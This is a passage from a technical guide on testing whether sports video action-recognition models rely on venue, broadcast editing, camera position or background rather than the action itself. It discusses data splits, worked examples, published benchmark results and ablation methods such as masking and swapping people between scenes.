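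A split by venue can still put the same athletes in both training and test data, because a visiting team plays in many halls with the same kit and technique. *Player Disjoint Multi-Task Tennis Stroke Analysis from Monocular Pose Sequences* (2026) holds out one player at a time, on the grounds that a random split lets a model exploit clothing, build, court lighting and camera angle. This keeps the test player's clothing and build out of the training data, but the lighting and angle are new only if that player was also on a different court.

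Holding out players and venues together is often impossible in a league, because each match links two teams, each team links several venues, and soon every clip belongs to one large group. *SoccerTrack v2* (2025) covers ten football matches, but one squad appears in four of them and another in three, so the dataset could be split by match but not by team. Two separate tests, one on new venues and one on new players, are usually more practical. Another option is to hold out a venue and delete its players' other clips from the training data, though this leaves a smaller training set.

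A stricter split does not always lower the score much. In *FERA*, Chen and Wang (2025) trained a network to recognise fencing moves from the positions of the fencers' joints, first dividing clips at random and then keeping all clips from a match in either the training or the test data. They measured F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted moves that are right with the share of real moves found. F1 was 0.517 with the random split and 0.513 with the split by match, a smaller difference than the variation between test parts. This is reassuring but unsurprising, because the network's input did not include the hall. The footage came from three competitions, and the training and test data could still share a competition or a fencer. Chen and Wang could not separate fencers because the broadcast records did not identify them consistently.

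*Associative Embedding for Game-Agnostic Team Discrimination* (2019) describes a model that sorts the basketball players in an image into their teams. The arena was visible in the model's input, but it did about equally well on new games and in new arenas. Recognising an arena would have helped little, because an arena does not reveal which player belongs to which team.

### A worked example with five halls

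Suppose a badminton federation has filmed clears, drops and smashes in five halls. Every hall has clears and drops, but only hall E has smashes. A network trained on a random share of the clips labels 93% of the clears and drops correctly. The developer then holds out one hall at a time and trains a new network on the other four. The last column shows the results.

| Hall | Clears | Drops | Smashes | Accuracy on clears and drops when held out |
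|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 84% |
| B | 120 | 80 | 0 | 79% |
| C | 90 | 110 | 0 | 81% |
| D | 110 | 90 | 0 | 58% |
| E | 80 | 120 | 90 | 78% |

Before training, the developer should check that each class appears in both the training and test data of every split. Smashes fail this check because they were all filmed in hall E. When hall E is held out, the training data contain no smashes, so the network gets all 90 wrong. Including them would cut the hall's score from 78% to 54%, a drop that reflects the filming schedule rather than the network's ability. When any other hall is held out, the test data contain no smashes. Therefore, no venue-held-out split of this footage can measure how well the network recognises a smash.

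The gap also affects the classifier itself, which could learn to predict smashes only in hall E and so miss every smash in a new hall. This failure would not show up in any of the table's scores. Filming even a few dozen smashes in two other halls would help more than adding hundreds from hall E. Until then, the developer can report new-venue accuracy for clears and drops, and test smashes on hall E footage from a separate day, noting that the hall is also in the training data.

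The average of the five scores is 76%, 17 points below the score on the random split. As with UCF Sports, the background accounts for only part of that difference, but a control can narrow down the causes. The developer divides hall D's 200 clears and drops by session into two halves of 100 and keeps one for testing. One network trains on the 800 clears and drops from the other halls. A second trains on 700 of those plus the other 100 from hall D. Both networks train on 800 clips and are tested on the same 100, so a consistent difference between their scores comes from training on footage from hall D. That difference still includes the effect of having seen the hall's players, unless different people played in the two sessions.

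The validation set should come from a hall that is in neither the training nor the test data. Developers usually use validation accuracy to choose the strength of regularisation and decide when to stop training. If the validation images come from the training halls, this favours settings that help the network memorise those halls. *Real-time CNN-based Segmentation Architecture for Ball Detection in a Single View Setup* (2020), a basketball study with 30 arenas, kept the test arenas separate but drew its validation images at random from the training arenas. Its test still measures accuracy on unseen arenas, but the chosen settings may suit familiar ones better. With five halls, a developer can train on three, validate on the fourth and test on the fifth. Using the test hall for validation as well would make the test result too optimistic.

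### How many venues are enough

The five halls contain 1,000 clears and drops, but clips from one hall share its light, its floor and many of its players, so the classifier tends to get them right or wrong together. The developer therefore has in effect five observations, which range from 58% to 84% and have a standard deviation of 10.3 points. A 95% confidence interval for the 76% average, based on the five halls, runs from about 63% to 89%. Treating the clips as independent would give a margin of error of only about 3 points. The wider interval is still approximate, because the five networks share most of their training data and the halls may not be typical of the ones where the classifier will be used.

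Adding more halls would narrow the interval, but adding clips from the same halls would barely change it. Testing on a single held-out venue gives even weaker evidence. If the federation had tested only on hall A, it would have reported 84% and never learned about the result in hall D. The report should therefore list each venue's score next to the average, along with the lowest score and the number of clips behind it. The footage from hall D is worth checking, since the result there may come from a dark floor, an unusual camera height or careless labels.

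Accuracy is hardest to measure for rare classes. *FOOTPASS* (2025), a football dataset with 54 matches, uses three matches for testing and three for validation, chosen so that each set has at least 15 visible examples of every class. That is enough to score every class, but not precisely. If a model finds 12 of 15 examples, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points if the examples are independent, and probably larger here because they come from only three matches. Choosing matches for their rare events may also make the test set unrepresentative of ordinary matches. Where some classes are much more common than others, the developer should also report the average of the per-class accuracies.

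A venue-held-out split can expose only cues that change from one venue to another. If the same crew films all five badminton halls and zooms in just before every drop shot, a model can use the zoom to predict the shot as well in the held-out hall as in the other four.

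## Checking whether the model relies on broadcast editing or camera position

The badminton crew's zoom is an example of broadcast framing, a television production's choices of camera position, zoom, cuts, replays and on-screen graphics. Broadcast framing predicts the label in any competent production because the director chooses shots according to what has just happened, whereas the hall predicts it only when some strokes were filmed more often in one hall than in another.

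*Smart Director* (2022) automates directing for live sport with a system that detects an event and then picks the camera. The paper also proposes switching to the commentators whenever the system detects a timeout. Human directors follow regular patterns too. *Beyond the Broadcast* (2025), which draws on annotated tennis coverage, associates wide shots mainly with tactical moments, medium shots with the rally and close-ups with the players' emotions after key points. A network that recognises a close-up of a face can therefore infer that a point has just ended, even if it cannot follow the ball.

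### How a production reveals the event

Football has the best records of these broadcasting habits. In *SoccerNet-v2* (2020), Deliège, Cioppa and colleagues labelled 110,458 events in 500 broadcast matches, using 17 classes such as goals, fouls and throw-ins. It is the standard dataset for action spotting, which means finding when an event happens in a long video and naming it. For 200 of the matches, they also labelled every camera change with one of 13 shot types, including the high main camera, close-ups of players or the referee, the bench, the crowd and the view from inside the goal. These broadcasts cut to another shot every nine seconds on average. Across the whole dataset, a match has about 66 replay shots.

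With these labels, a developer can audit the editing in the same way as the venue. The developer counts how often each type of shot appears in the ten seconds after each class of event, and does the same for random moments in the same matches. If close-ups of the referee follow most fouls but few throw-ins, a network can use them to predict fouls. For a more thorough audit, the developer trains a classifier only on the sequence of shot types and cuts. Any accuracy above chance comes from the editing, since the classifier has no access to the players or the ball.

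Cioppa, Deliège and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Context-Aware Loss Function for Action Spotting in Soccer Videos* that replays, special camera views and celebrations make goals easier to spot. Cards and substitutions have fewer such cues, though the broadcaster usually replays the foul after a card.

Cioppa and colleagues deliberately use the aftermath of an event in training. Their loss function rewards the network for giving frames after an event a high score for that event. The reward fades over 60 seconds for goals and 10 seconds for cards and substitutions, the lengths that worked best in a search. This treatment of the surrounding frames gave an average-mAP of 62.5, compared with 57.8 when only the exact frame of the event counted as positive. Average-mAP runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of events found, averaged over classes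 and over tolerances of 5 to 60 seconds.

The same paper describes a case in which the network reported a substitution that had not happened, in the second half of a match between Barcelona and Paris Saint-Germain. The frame shows the illuminated board that officials hold up to announce a substitution. The commentator was also expecting one, but the network had no sound. Cioppa and colleagues presume that the board caused the prediction and consider the association correct. They did not cover the board and run the network again, which would have tested their explanation.

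In professional football, the substitution board is good evidence that a substitution is coming, but the event labelled in this dataset is the moment the new player enters the field. In amateur matches, players may come on without any board. A network that depends on the board would report substitutions too early in professional matches and miss them in amateur matches where no board is used.

On-screen graphics can reveal an event even more directly. The score in the corner changes after a goal, and a caption may announce a substitution. Whether a model can use these graphics depends partly on how its input is prepared. Shrinking each frame to 398 by 224 pixels and keeping only the central square removes 87 pixels from each side, often including the score.

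Sound carries several cues, including the referee's whistle and the commentary. Deliège and colleagues compared a network that used only pictures with a similar one that also used sound. Adding sound raised average-mAP from 32.0 to 55.5 for fouls and from 54.9 to 69.7 for goals. Much of the gain for fouls probably comes from the whistle, which a microphone beside an amateur pitch would also pick up. A model could not rely on commentary in the same way, because most amateur matches have none.

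Many soccer events can be detected from the words of the commentary alone. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Need Large VLMs for Spotting Soccer Actions?*, gave transcripts to three copies of a small language model, each with different instructions, and accepted an event if at least two copies reported one. This method reached an average-mAP of 64.5 on SoccerNet-v2, compared with 79.2 for a strong video model. A baseline that guessed events at the times of the commentator's sentences, without using the words, scored 12.0.

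Deliège and colleagues found that broadcasts omit 18% of events, for instance when a replay of a missed shot continues through the goal kick. The best network they tested scored 29.0 on these unseen events and 42.1 on visible ones, although the two groups may differ in their mix of classes. The network must have inferred the unseen events from the surrounding footage. Such inference can be sound, since the rules require a goal kick after many missed shots.

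### When these cues are acceptable

Deliège and colleagues list video indexing as one use for action spotting. In a broadcaster's own archive, a model can rely on cuts, replays and graphics as safely as on courts and fairways. Predictions do not need to be fast there, and an editor can still find a goal from a prediction that comes a few seconds after it.

Even in an archive, the cues can mislead, because a disallowed goal may produce the same celebration and replays as one that counts, and programmes show goals again at half-time. In *Zero-Shot Multimodal Event Spotting in Soccer Broadcasts*, Kamal, Hasan and Braskich (2026) tested general-purpose models that they had not trained on football. Each model received a grid of still frames from a 15-second clip, a transcript of the commentary and an instruction to distinguish live play from replays. Kamal and colleagues inspected four predicted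 goals from one match by hand and found that one came from a recap of an earlier goal. The instruction therefore did not always prevent this error, though four predictions are too few to estimate how often it happens.

The same study gives a rough idea of how pictures and commentary combine. In one match, F1 was 0.50 with commentary alone, 0.64 with frames alone and 0.72 with both. Commentary alone found only 22% of missed shots, whereas the combination found 78%.

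A live system that must report a goal within two seconds cannot wait for the replay or other later footage. Deliège and colleagues also hope that action spotting will help to automate editing in lower leagues, but software that chooses the camera has to recognise a goal before it can cut to the scorer. A network that had learned to recognise goals from such cuts would depend on a cue that its own output is supposed to trigger.

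A coach's single-camera recording has none of the editing cues found in broadcasts. A developer who trains on broadcasts and deploys on such recordings needs to know how much of the model's accuracy depends on those cues.

### Football without the cuts

In *Beyond the Premier*, Cabado, Cioppa and colleagues (2024) took networks trained on SoccerNet broadcasts and tested them on three other sources. The first was uncut main-camera footage of nine Swiss Super League matches, with 2,387 events, filmed by a human operator who followed the play with a professional camera. The others were a semi-professional match from Luxembourg and an amateur match from Seville, with about 165 events each, both filmed with a non-professional camera steered by software.

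The table gives two versions of average-mAP, with the tight score first. The tight version allows an error of 1 to 5 seconds, and the loose version allows 5 to 60 seconds.

| Network | Edited broadcasts | Uncut Swiss feed | AI-piloted, Luxembourg | AI-piloted, Seville |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetVLAD | 4.2 / 31.4 | 0.7 / 11.0 | 1.7 / 7.3 | 0.4 / 2.2 |
| CALF | 14.1 / 41.6 | 5.1 / 21.0 | 0.7 / 5.3 | 0.4 / 4.7 |
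| NetVLAD++ | 11.5 / 53.4 | 4.4 / 33.3 | 2.2 / 12.4 | 1.1 / 13.8 |
| E2E-Spot | 61.8 / 74.1 | 70.0 / 73.9 | 24.1 / 32.7 | 19.6 / 30.3 |
| COMEDIAN | 71.6 / 76.6 | 72.4 / 75.9 | 41.3 / 49.6 | 25.9 / 36.1 |

NetVLAD, CALF and NetVLAD++ are older, feature-based networks. They learn only from summaries of two frames per second, which a separate network produces in advance. E2E-Spot and COMEDIAN are end-to-end networks, whose training also adjusts the part that processes the pixels. The COMEDIAN row shows the version that did best on the new footage.

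Cabado and colleagues' results for E2E-Spot do not support their conclusion that the quality of the editing has the greatest effect on transfer. The model's tight score rose from 61.8 to 70.0 when all the cuts, replays and close-ups were removed. The large fall came between the Swiss feed and the AI-piloted feeds, none of which is edited. Something else must explain the fall, such as the camera, the way it follows the ball, the level of play or the ground. The comparison can't separate these possible causes because they all changed together.

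The rise to 70.0 probably doesn't mean that uncut footage is easier, because the Swiss matches contain no red cards and so lack two of the 17 classes, both rare. If E2E-Spot scored zero on those two classes in the broadcasts, its average over the other 15 was already 70.1. Under the same assumption, its loose score on broadcasts rises from 74.1 to 83.9, compared with 73.9 on the Swiss feed. The loose score may therefore have dropped by up to ten points on the 15 classes that both sets share.

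The results for the older networks fit the paper's conclusion better. CALF, NetVLAD and NetVLAD++ each lost about 20 points on the loose score without the editing. An unfamiliar league could also cause a drop, but Cabado and colleagues measured that separately by training on one league and testing on the others, all with edited broadcasts. NetVLAD++ lost up to 24 points when trained on the French league, which had the fewest training matches, and at most 12.5 when trained on any other league. Most of the evidence therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the older networks relied on editing.

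The tight scores suggest the same thing. On the broadcasts, NetVLAD++ scored 53.4 with the loose tolerance but only 11.5 with the tight one, so it often detected an event at roughly the right time but not the exact time. This could be because it recognises replays and celebrations, but it could also be because it uses only two frames per second and analyses them in 15-second windows.

E2E-Spot may have handled the Swiss feed because the main camera is on screen for most of a normal broadcast, so its training data contained many hours of similar footage. This would also explain why the change of camera in Luxembourg and Seville reduced its performance more than the loss of editing did.

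Those two results come from one match each, and they are unstable. Four versions of COMEDIAN scored between 70.7 and 73.1 on the broadcasts but between 25.1 and 41.3 on the Luxembourg match. Scores also vary widely among edited broadcasts. E2E-Spot, trained on all six competitions, had a tight score of 51.9 on Italian matches and 79.7 on French ones, although the French test set has only two matches and no red cards. The drops in score on the AI-piloted matches are too large to dismiss, but they do not establish how the network would do on football filmed by AI-piloted cameras in general.

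Cabado and colleagues also found that the networks trained only on European competition matches came closest to those trained on everything. They suggest that the variety of stadiums and broadcasting equipment helped. The amount of footage is unlikely to be the reason, since the Spanish league supplied slightly more training matches.

### Tennis from the side of the court

*Can Event Detectors Leave the Broadcast Camera?* (Soeiro-Vuong and Rochet, October 2026), a tennis benchmark, isolates the camera's position somewhat better. Soeiro-Vuong and Rochet labelled 345 ball bounces and racket hits in eight clips: three from broadcasts, two from fixed elevated cameras, and three from phones or cameras at court level. They tested the published E2E-Spot model, which had been trained on 28 broadcast matches from the US Open and Wimbledon, and counted a prediction as correct if it fell within 0.15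 seconds of the event.

The table shows the F1 scores for bounces. The fine-tuned network is a smaller version of E2E-Spot, trained further on seven of the clips and then tested on the eighth. RallyArb, the benchmark team's own method, applies fixed rules to the ball's path and the players' poses.

| Camera | Clips | E2E-Spot | E2E-Spot, fine-tuned | RallyArb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | 3 | 0.989 | 0.957 | 0.709 |
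| Fixed elevated | 2 | 0.667 | 0.794 | 0.647 |
| Phone or court level | 3 | 0.130 | 0.603 | 0.831 |

E2E-Spot made no false predictions on the phone and court-level clips, but its scores correspond to detecting only 3 of 43 bounces and 3 of 36 hits.

Court surface does not explain the difference. One broadcast clip shows the 2025 Roland-Garros final, which was played on clay. None of the training matches were on clay, but E2E-Spot still scored 1.000 on this clip for both bounces and hits. A test on broadcasts from held-out venues would therefore have given this network a perfect result without revealing that it fails on video filmed from beside the court.

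The standard of play does not explain the poor results on court-level clips either. One of these clips shows professionals practising on a hard court, yet E2E-Spot found only 2 of 15 bounces and no hits. It did much better on a clip of amateurs playing on indoor clay in front of a fixed camera, with an F1 of 0.81 for bounces and 0.75 for hits. Camera position is the most plausible cause, although no two clips show the same match.

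Cropping may explain part of the failure. E2E-Spot uses only the central square of each frame, as its published instructions require. Soeiro-Vuong and Rochet checked the events on the phone and court-level clips for which they had tracked the ball. The ball was outside the square in 15 of 32 events on one clip, 6 of 21 on another and 3 of 18 on the third, or about a third overall (24 of 71). Most of the events that E2E-Spot missed therefore happened inside the square, but anyone who repeats this comparison should check the crop before attributing the failure to the training data.

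Fine-tuning on very little footage raised the bounce score from 0.235 to 0.800 on the professional practice clip and from 0.167 to 0.778 on a low-angle recording on grass. On the third clip, which was filmed on a phone at a grazing angle to the court, the score reached only 0.200. This was also the clip where the ball was outside the square for nearly half of the events.

The original training on broadcasts was still useful. When Soeiro-Vuong and Rochet repeated the fine-tuning with a network trained only on photographs, it made no confident predictions on any clip. The broadcast-trained network had apparently learned something about bounces and hits that a few new examples could adapt to another viewpoint.

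The sample is only eight clips, and on the four set aside for testing, the 95% interval for E2E-Spot's bounce score runs from 0.44 to 0.99. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because E2E-Spot scored far below RallyArb on all three phone and court-level clips. Soeiro-Vuong and Rochet had used two of these three clips to adjust RallyArb's rules, which gave it an advantage on them, but RallyArb also scored 0.842 on the third.

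The choice of clips can reverse the ranking of two systems. RallyArb beat E2E-Spot by 0.852 to 0.557 on the four development clips, only one of which is a broadcast, but lost by 0.621 to 0.776 on the four test clips, where broadcasts supply about half of the events. Developers should therefore report a separate score for each kind of camera.

### Free throws in another league

Broadcasters' camera habits can matter for one class and not for others. In *Ontology Based Global and Collective Motion Patterns for Event Classification*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2019) built a basketball classifier on the assumption that broadcasters film the same event with similar camera movements. Its input was optical flow, which records how far and in which direction each point moves between two frames. This removes the colours of the court and kit but keeps the camera movement.

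Wu and colleagues trained an optical-flow classifier on 200 American college games. It recognised 93% of 157 free throws in 50 other college games, while the same design using ordinary frames recognised 21%. The optical-flow classifier recognised none of the 16 free throws in two professional games, one from the NBA and one from the Chinese professional league.

Accuracy on the other common events changed much less. It fell from 69% to 57% on three-pointers and from 56% to 53% on other two-point shots, and rose from 44% to 49% on layups. Accuracy on slam dunks also fell to zero, but the network had recognised few of them in the college games. A general difficulty with new leagues would not explain why free throws were affected so much more than the other common events, and Wu and colleagues point out that the two new games showed free throws very differently.

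Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. They could have estimated the camera's movement, subtracted it from the optical flow and trained the network again. If the new network recognised free throws in all three leagues, camera movement would be the likely cause of the earlier errors. The number of free throws is also small, but the result is unlikely to be an accident. A classifier with a true accuracy of 17% would get all 16 wrong only about one time in twenty, assuming that the clips are independent.

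The same paper describes a cue that remained useful when the league changed. A second network used still frames from just after each shot to decide whether the ball had gone in. It was right more than 99% of the time on college games and 92% to 95% of the time on professional ones. Players fight for the rebound after a miss, and the other team restarts play after a basket. These reactions follow from the rules of basketball, so they do not depend on who directs the broadcast.

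### Why a drop does not prove a shortcut

A network can fail on new footage without having used a shortcut. Suppose it learned to recognise bounces only from the ball's path and was never trained on footage from beside the court. The ball's path is legitimate evidence, but it looks different from there. Bounces and hits appear in different parts of the picture from a high camera, while from a low one, a bounce and a hit at the far end can be a few pixels apart.

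Other changes can produce the same drop. The ball may be blurred or outside the crop, the new annotators may time events differently, or the new footage may contain a different mix of classes. Kamal and colleagues found that CALF and NetVLAD++ reached F1 scores of 0.20 and 0.38 on their three matches, although these were professional broadcasts with normal editing. They mention different labelling conventions as a possible reason.

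A stable average does not prove that the network doesn't rely on the editing. Goals are one of the 15 classes in the Swiss matches. If E2E-Spot's score for goals had fallen by 50 points when the celebrations and replays disappeared, the average would have dropped by only 3.3 points. Because goals are edited so heavily, a developer should check the score for goals separately.

If a network fails on new footage but does well after fine-tuning on similar footage, the picture must contain enough information for the task, so the original training was at fault. This does not show whether the network had learned a shortcut or merely lacked experience of the viewpoint.

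### The same match with and without the production

A direct test keeps the match fixed and changes only the production. Broadcasters often record the main camera separately, so a developer may be able to obtain both the finished programme and the uncut footage. These show the same players and events in the same light. After aligning the two recordings in time, the developer can switch three things on or off:

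- the editing, by using either the finished programme or the main camera alone
- the graphics, by covering them in the programme or adding them to the main-camera footage
- the commentary, by keeping it or replacing it with commentary from a quiet part of another match

This gives eight versions of every match. Testing all eight matters because one cue can substitute for another. A network that recognises goals from either replays or commentary may lose little accuracy when one is removed but a great deal when both are.

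Each alteration needs its own control. A grey patch over the on-screen score is an unfamiliar object, so the developer should also test whether a patch of the same size elsewhere in the frame changes the predictions. Replacing the commentary is better than muting it, because silence may not have appeared in the training data. The evaluation should include only events visible in both recordings; otherwise, the main camera has an unfair advantage whenever the programme cuts away from play.

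Suppose a developer runs this test on 12 matches with a network trained on broadcasts. The table shows invented numbers for five of the eight versions.

| Version | Goals found (of 36) | Corners found (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Full programme | 33 | 102 |
| Programme without graphics | 32 | 102 |
| Programme with other commentary | 31 | 101 |
| Main camera with graphics and commentary | 24 | 99 |
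| Main camera alone | 15 | 98 |

The network finds nearly as many corners in the uncut footage as in the programme, so the main-camera picture itself is not the problem. However, it finds only 15 goals in the uncut footage, compared with 33 in the programme. Removing only the graphics, the commentary or the editing reduces the number of goals found by 1, 2 and 9 respectively, a total of 12. Removing all three together reduces it by 18, which suggests that the network can rely on some of these cues when others are missing.

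This still doesn't prove a shortcut. A replay from behind the goal may show the ball crossing the line more clearly than the main camera does, so the network may have lost real evidence. The developer therefore needs a second test that adds the cue where no event has happened. For example, the developer could insert celebrations from other matches after each of 40 missed shots, without showing the ball going in. A comparison set would have ordinary close-ups of the same length in the same places.

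If the network predicts 3 goals after the ordinary close-ups and 24 after the celebrations, the celebrations alone are triggering many of its predictions, which would demonstrate a shortcut. If both counts are low, the network probably needed the replays for their view of the ball. Because clips from the same match share a director and a stadium, the developer should check that the difference appears in most matches.

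If the main-camera footage is unavailable, the developer can run a simpler check by ending each video at the first cut after the event. A network that recognises the goal itself should still find it, but one that depends on the aftermath will not. This works only for events that the programme shows live. The developer should also shorten some uneventful stretches in the same way, to check that the sudden ending does not affect the predictions.

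Testing the effect of camera position requires two simultaneous recordings of the same match. A developer could put a phone on a tripod beside the court during a televised tennis match and compare the model's predictions on the phone and broadcast footage stroke by stroke. The players, surface and light would be the same in both recordings, unlike in the eight tennis clips. To check whether the phone footage contains enough information to label the strokes, the developer could ask a person to label it without seeing the broadcast, and fine-tune a copy of the network on phone footage from other matches.

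A developer who suspects that the network relies on a camera habit, such as the one for free throws, can look for clips where the usual camera shot appears but the event does not follow. Referees sometimes stop play after the players have lined up and before the shooter releases the ball. If the network confidently predicts a free throw in those clips, it is responding to the preparation or the camera. Testing it on clips of the same line-up from a different camera would separate the two.

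## Removing or replacing the scene to see what the model uses

To test whether a model uses the scene behind the athlete, researchers can remove or alter the scene, keep the rest of the video the same, and see how the predictions change. They call this ablation, and it works for the production too. The simplest ablations take a few lines of code, but the most informative one moves the athlete into another scene, which requires software that can cut people out of video.

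Testing a trained model on altered clips measures what that model relies on, while training a new model on them measures how much information about the label the clips still contain. The two results can differ widely, so developers should state which one they are reporting.

### One frame, or all frames in the wrong order

In the single-frame test, the developer picks one frame from a clip, repeats it to the clip's full length and runs the model on the result. If accuracy hardly falls, the model needs little information about movement to predict these labels. This alone is not evidence of background bias, because the frame also shows the athlete's posture and equipment, and a racket high above the head is good evidence of a serve. If accuracy falls a lot, the model uses something that changes over time, which could be the swing or the camera's movement. The developer should try several frames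 per clip, since one may come from before the action starts.

Datasets differ in how much a still frame reveals about the action, as the earlier scores on UCF101 and Diving48 showed. HMDB51, a set of 51 everyday and sporting actions, falls between the two. In their paper on static bias, Li and colleagues cite a network that scored 49.0% on HMDB51 with eight frames per clip.

Shuffling plays all the frames of a video in random order, which preserves the backgrounds and postures but not the sequence of movement. A model that stays accurate on shuffled video does not need the order of the frames. A drop in accuracy shows that the model depends on the order, but it can also depend on the background. Shuffling also creates jumps between frames that a camera would not record, which may cause errors in a network that compares neighbouring frames.

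In *What Happens When*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that video language models, which answer questions about a video in words, still did well on existing tests when given shuffled videos. In a second experiment, GPT-4o had to put the events of instructional videos in order. It got the whole sequence right for 40.8% of the videos in one dataset, but for only 2.1% after the researchers rearranged the events. For 80% of the videos that it got right only in their original form, it gave the same answer to both versions, apparently relying on the usual sequence. A model that summarises tennis points could likewise report a serve, a return and a volley whatever the players did.

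GPT-4o could follow the order of events even when they had no usual sequence. When Ahn and colleagues joined four unrelated clips, it ordered them correctly in 80% of cases, close to the human score of 85%. With eight clips, it scored 52%, while people scored 80%.

*Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning*, by Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), tests newer models on 1,507 pairs of videos. The two videos in a pair share a scene and a question but need different answers, because one is a reversed, mirrored or rearranged version of the other. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 71.7% of the pairs and GPT-5.1 for 44.9%. Their accuracy on the unaltered videos alone was 88.3% and 76.7%, which implies 76.1% and 50.7% on the altered ones. Some of that gap may arise because reversed video looks odd. The models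 also received only 32 frames per video, so most of a quick movement could fall between two frames.

Such alterations can change the correct label of a sports clip, so each one needs some thought. A right-hander's forehand looks like a left-hander's forehand when mirrored, so the label should stay the same. A forward somersault played in reverse looks like a backward one, so its label should change, while a reversed dive has no valid label.

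### Hiding the person

If a model still predicts the action when the person is hidden, it must be using the surroundings or traces of the person left in the picture. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may rely on the scene only when a person is visible, or the covered area may disrupt its predictions.

*Human Action Recognition without Human* (He, Shirakabe and colleagues, 2016) reports an early version of this test. The researchers used a network with one part for ordinary frames and another for optical flow, which scored 84.3% on UCF101. When they blacked out the centre of every frame, the network still scored 47.4%, compared with about 1% for chance on 101 actions. With only the centre visible, it scored 56.9%. The appearance of the surroundings was more useful than their movement, since without the centre the part for frames scored 45.3% and the part for optical flow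 scored 26.8%.

A mask over the centre is crude because people do not stay there. In 1,114 of the 3,783 videos, He and colleagues found that it hid the person only partly, and a visible arm or leg may have helped the network. The mask also hides the scenery around the person, so the version with only the centre visible contains background too. The network had not been trained on images with large black areas, which may have lowered both scores. The two scores add up to more than 100%, so the network must have recognised some clips from either part alone, and the scores cannot be read as the shares of accuracy that come from the person and the background.

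Weinzaepfel and Rogez used software to detect the people in each frame of Kinetics, link them over time and paint grey boxes over them. In another version, they painted everything outside the boxes instead. They trained a network on each version, including the original footage, and tested it on all three.

| Trained on | Ordinary clips | People hidden | Background hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips | 74.5% | 38.7% | 45.7% |
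| People hidden | 65.7% | 63.9% | 41.8% |
| Background hidden | 65.8% | 45.7% | 65.3% |

The network trained on ordinary clips still scored 38.7% across 400 actions when the people were hidden. The second row is more informative about the dataset, because a network that had never seen a person in training scored 65.7% on ordinary clips, only 8.8 points lower than one trained normally.

The table also shows why a low score on altered clips is hard to interpret. The clips with hidden people contained enough information for 63.9% accuracy, but the ordinary network reached only 38.7% on them. The network may have relied less on the scene, or the grey boxes may have confused it. The same doubt applies to the clips with a hidden background, where training on similar footage raised accuracy from 45.7% to 65.3%.

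Accuracy on some sports even rose when people were hidden during training, from 62% to 72% on the long jump and from 66% to 74% on basketball. But each class has only about 50 test clips, so these gains are four or five clips each. They are also among the ten largest in 400 classes, and chance would produce some gains of this size across that many classes.

Bounding boxes also leave some of the background visible. Weinzaepfel and Rogez point out that the box around a slalom skier still contains a lot of snow, so even their "background hidden" clips do not isolate the body.

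### Cutting people out precisely

Chung, Wu and Russakovsky, in *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation* (2022), replaced boxes with outlines. Their Human-centric Analysis Toolkit (HAT) first uses a segmentation network, which decides for every pixel whether it belongs to a person. It then makes three kinds of video:

- Human-Only videos keep the person's pixels and paint everything else in one colour.
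- Background-Only videos remove the person, and a second network fills the gap with plausible scenery.
- Action-Swap videos place the person from one clip on the filled background of another.

The Human-Only videos replace the background with the average colour of the whole dataset. The average colour of a single clip would reveal the setting, since it would be green for a football pitch and blue for a pool.

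Chung and colleagues tested 74 published networks trained on Kinetics, without retraining them. On Background-Only videos, which have the people removed, the networks kept about 70% of their original accuracy. A version of SlowFast, one of the better networks, scored 78.1% on ordinary clips and 56.1% on Background-Only videos. On Human-Only videos, accuracy was only around 20%.

The gap suggests strong background bias, but its size is uncertain. The Human-Only video shows a figure on a plain colour, which is less like normal footage than the slightly smeared room in the Background-Only video, and the results of Weinzaepfel and Rogez show how much unfamiliar input can reduce accuracy. HAT also treats anything a person holds as background. In tennis, the Human-Only video therefore has no racket or ball, while the Background-Only video may keep both. A model that follows the ball after the player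 is removed is using legitimate evidence, but the test would count this as background bias. Anyone applying HAT to a sport with equipment should therefore segment the equipment separately and decide which version it belongs in.

### Moving the person to another scene

In an action-swap video, the person and the background point to different labels, so the prediction shows which one the model followed. Suppose a developer makes 200 such badminton videos by pasting players onto backgrounds from clips of a different stroke. If the player hits a smash and the background comes from a clear, a prediction of "smash" counts towards swap human accuracy (SHAcc) and "clear" counts towards swap background error (SBErr). If the model predicts the player's stroke for 90 videos, the background's stroke for 70 and a third stroke, such as a drop, for the other 40, SHAcc is 45% and SBErr is 35%.

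When the person and the background suggested different actions, the 74 networks chose the person's action 16.8% of the time on average (SHAcc) and the background's 29.5% of the time (SBErr). They chose neither in the remaining 53.7% of cases, so the conflicting background is not the only reason these videos are hard to classify.

One of those reasons is the pasting itself. As a control, Chung and colleagues pasted the person onto a different background from the same class. The SlowFast network mentioned above then scored 69.6%, compared with 18.2% on random swaps. Both sets contain cut edges and mismatched light, so these cannot explain most of the difference. The control has a weakness, though, because the background alone is often enough to identify the class in a same-class swap. A network could score well even if the cutting had ruined the image of the person.

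Scores also depend on which background is swapped in. Chung and colleagues used a scene-recognition network to find classes with similar and dissimilar settings. When the new background came from one of the five most similar classes, SlowFast's SHAcc was 29.2% and its SBErr was 29.4%. When it came from one of the 200 least similar classes, SHAcc was 15.4% and SBErr was 40.0%. Strokes in one sport usually share a similar setting, so scores on swaps between badminton halls are not comparable with scores on swaps between a kitchen and a ski slope.

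SHAcc and SBErr can rise together. One network design had an SHAcc of 19.5% and an SBErr of 30.8%, while a version first trained on 65 million social-media videos scored 25.2% and 32.1%. The extra training made it better at recognising both people and places, and it gave fewer unrelated answers. Quoting only SHAcc would make this look like a reduction in background bias.

Other design choices had little effect on how much accuracy the networks kept without people. One design kept 67.9% of its accuracy after training on eight frames per clip and 69.4% after training on three. Another kept 67.5% when its frames came from the whole clip and 70.3% when they came from one short stretch. Both differences fit the idea that a network with less movement to learn from relies more on the scene, but they are too small to guide the choice of a model.

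### Classifiers, image-text models and video language models

Zhou and colleagues used HAT's random swaps to compare different kinds of model. Slow-Only is an ordinary video classifier. CLIP and SigLIP2, which were trained to match images with captions, choose the label whose text best fits the video's middle frame. InternVL3 is a video language model that answers questions, so it chose from five options: the person's action, the background's action and three random ones. Zhou and colleagues tested the other models both with these options and with all 400 labels.

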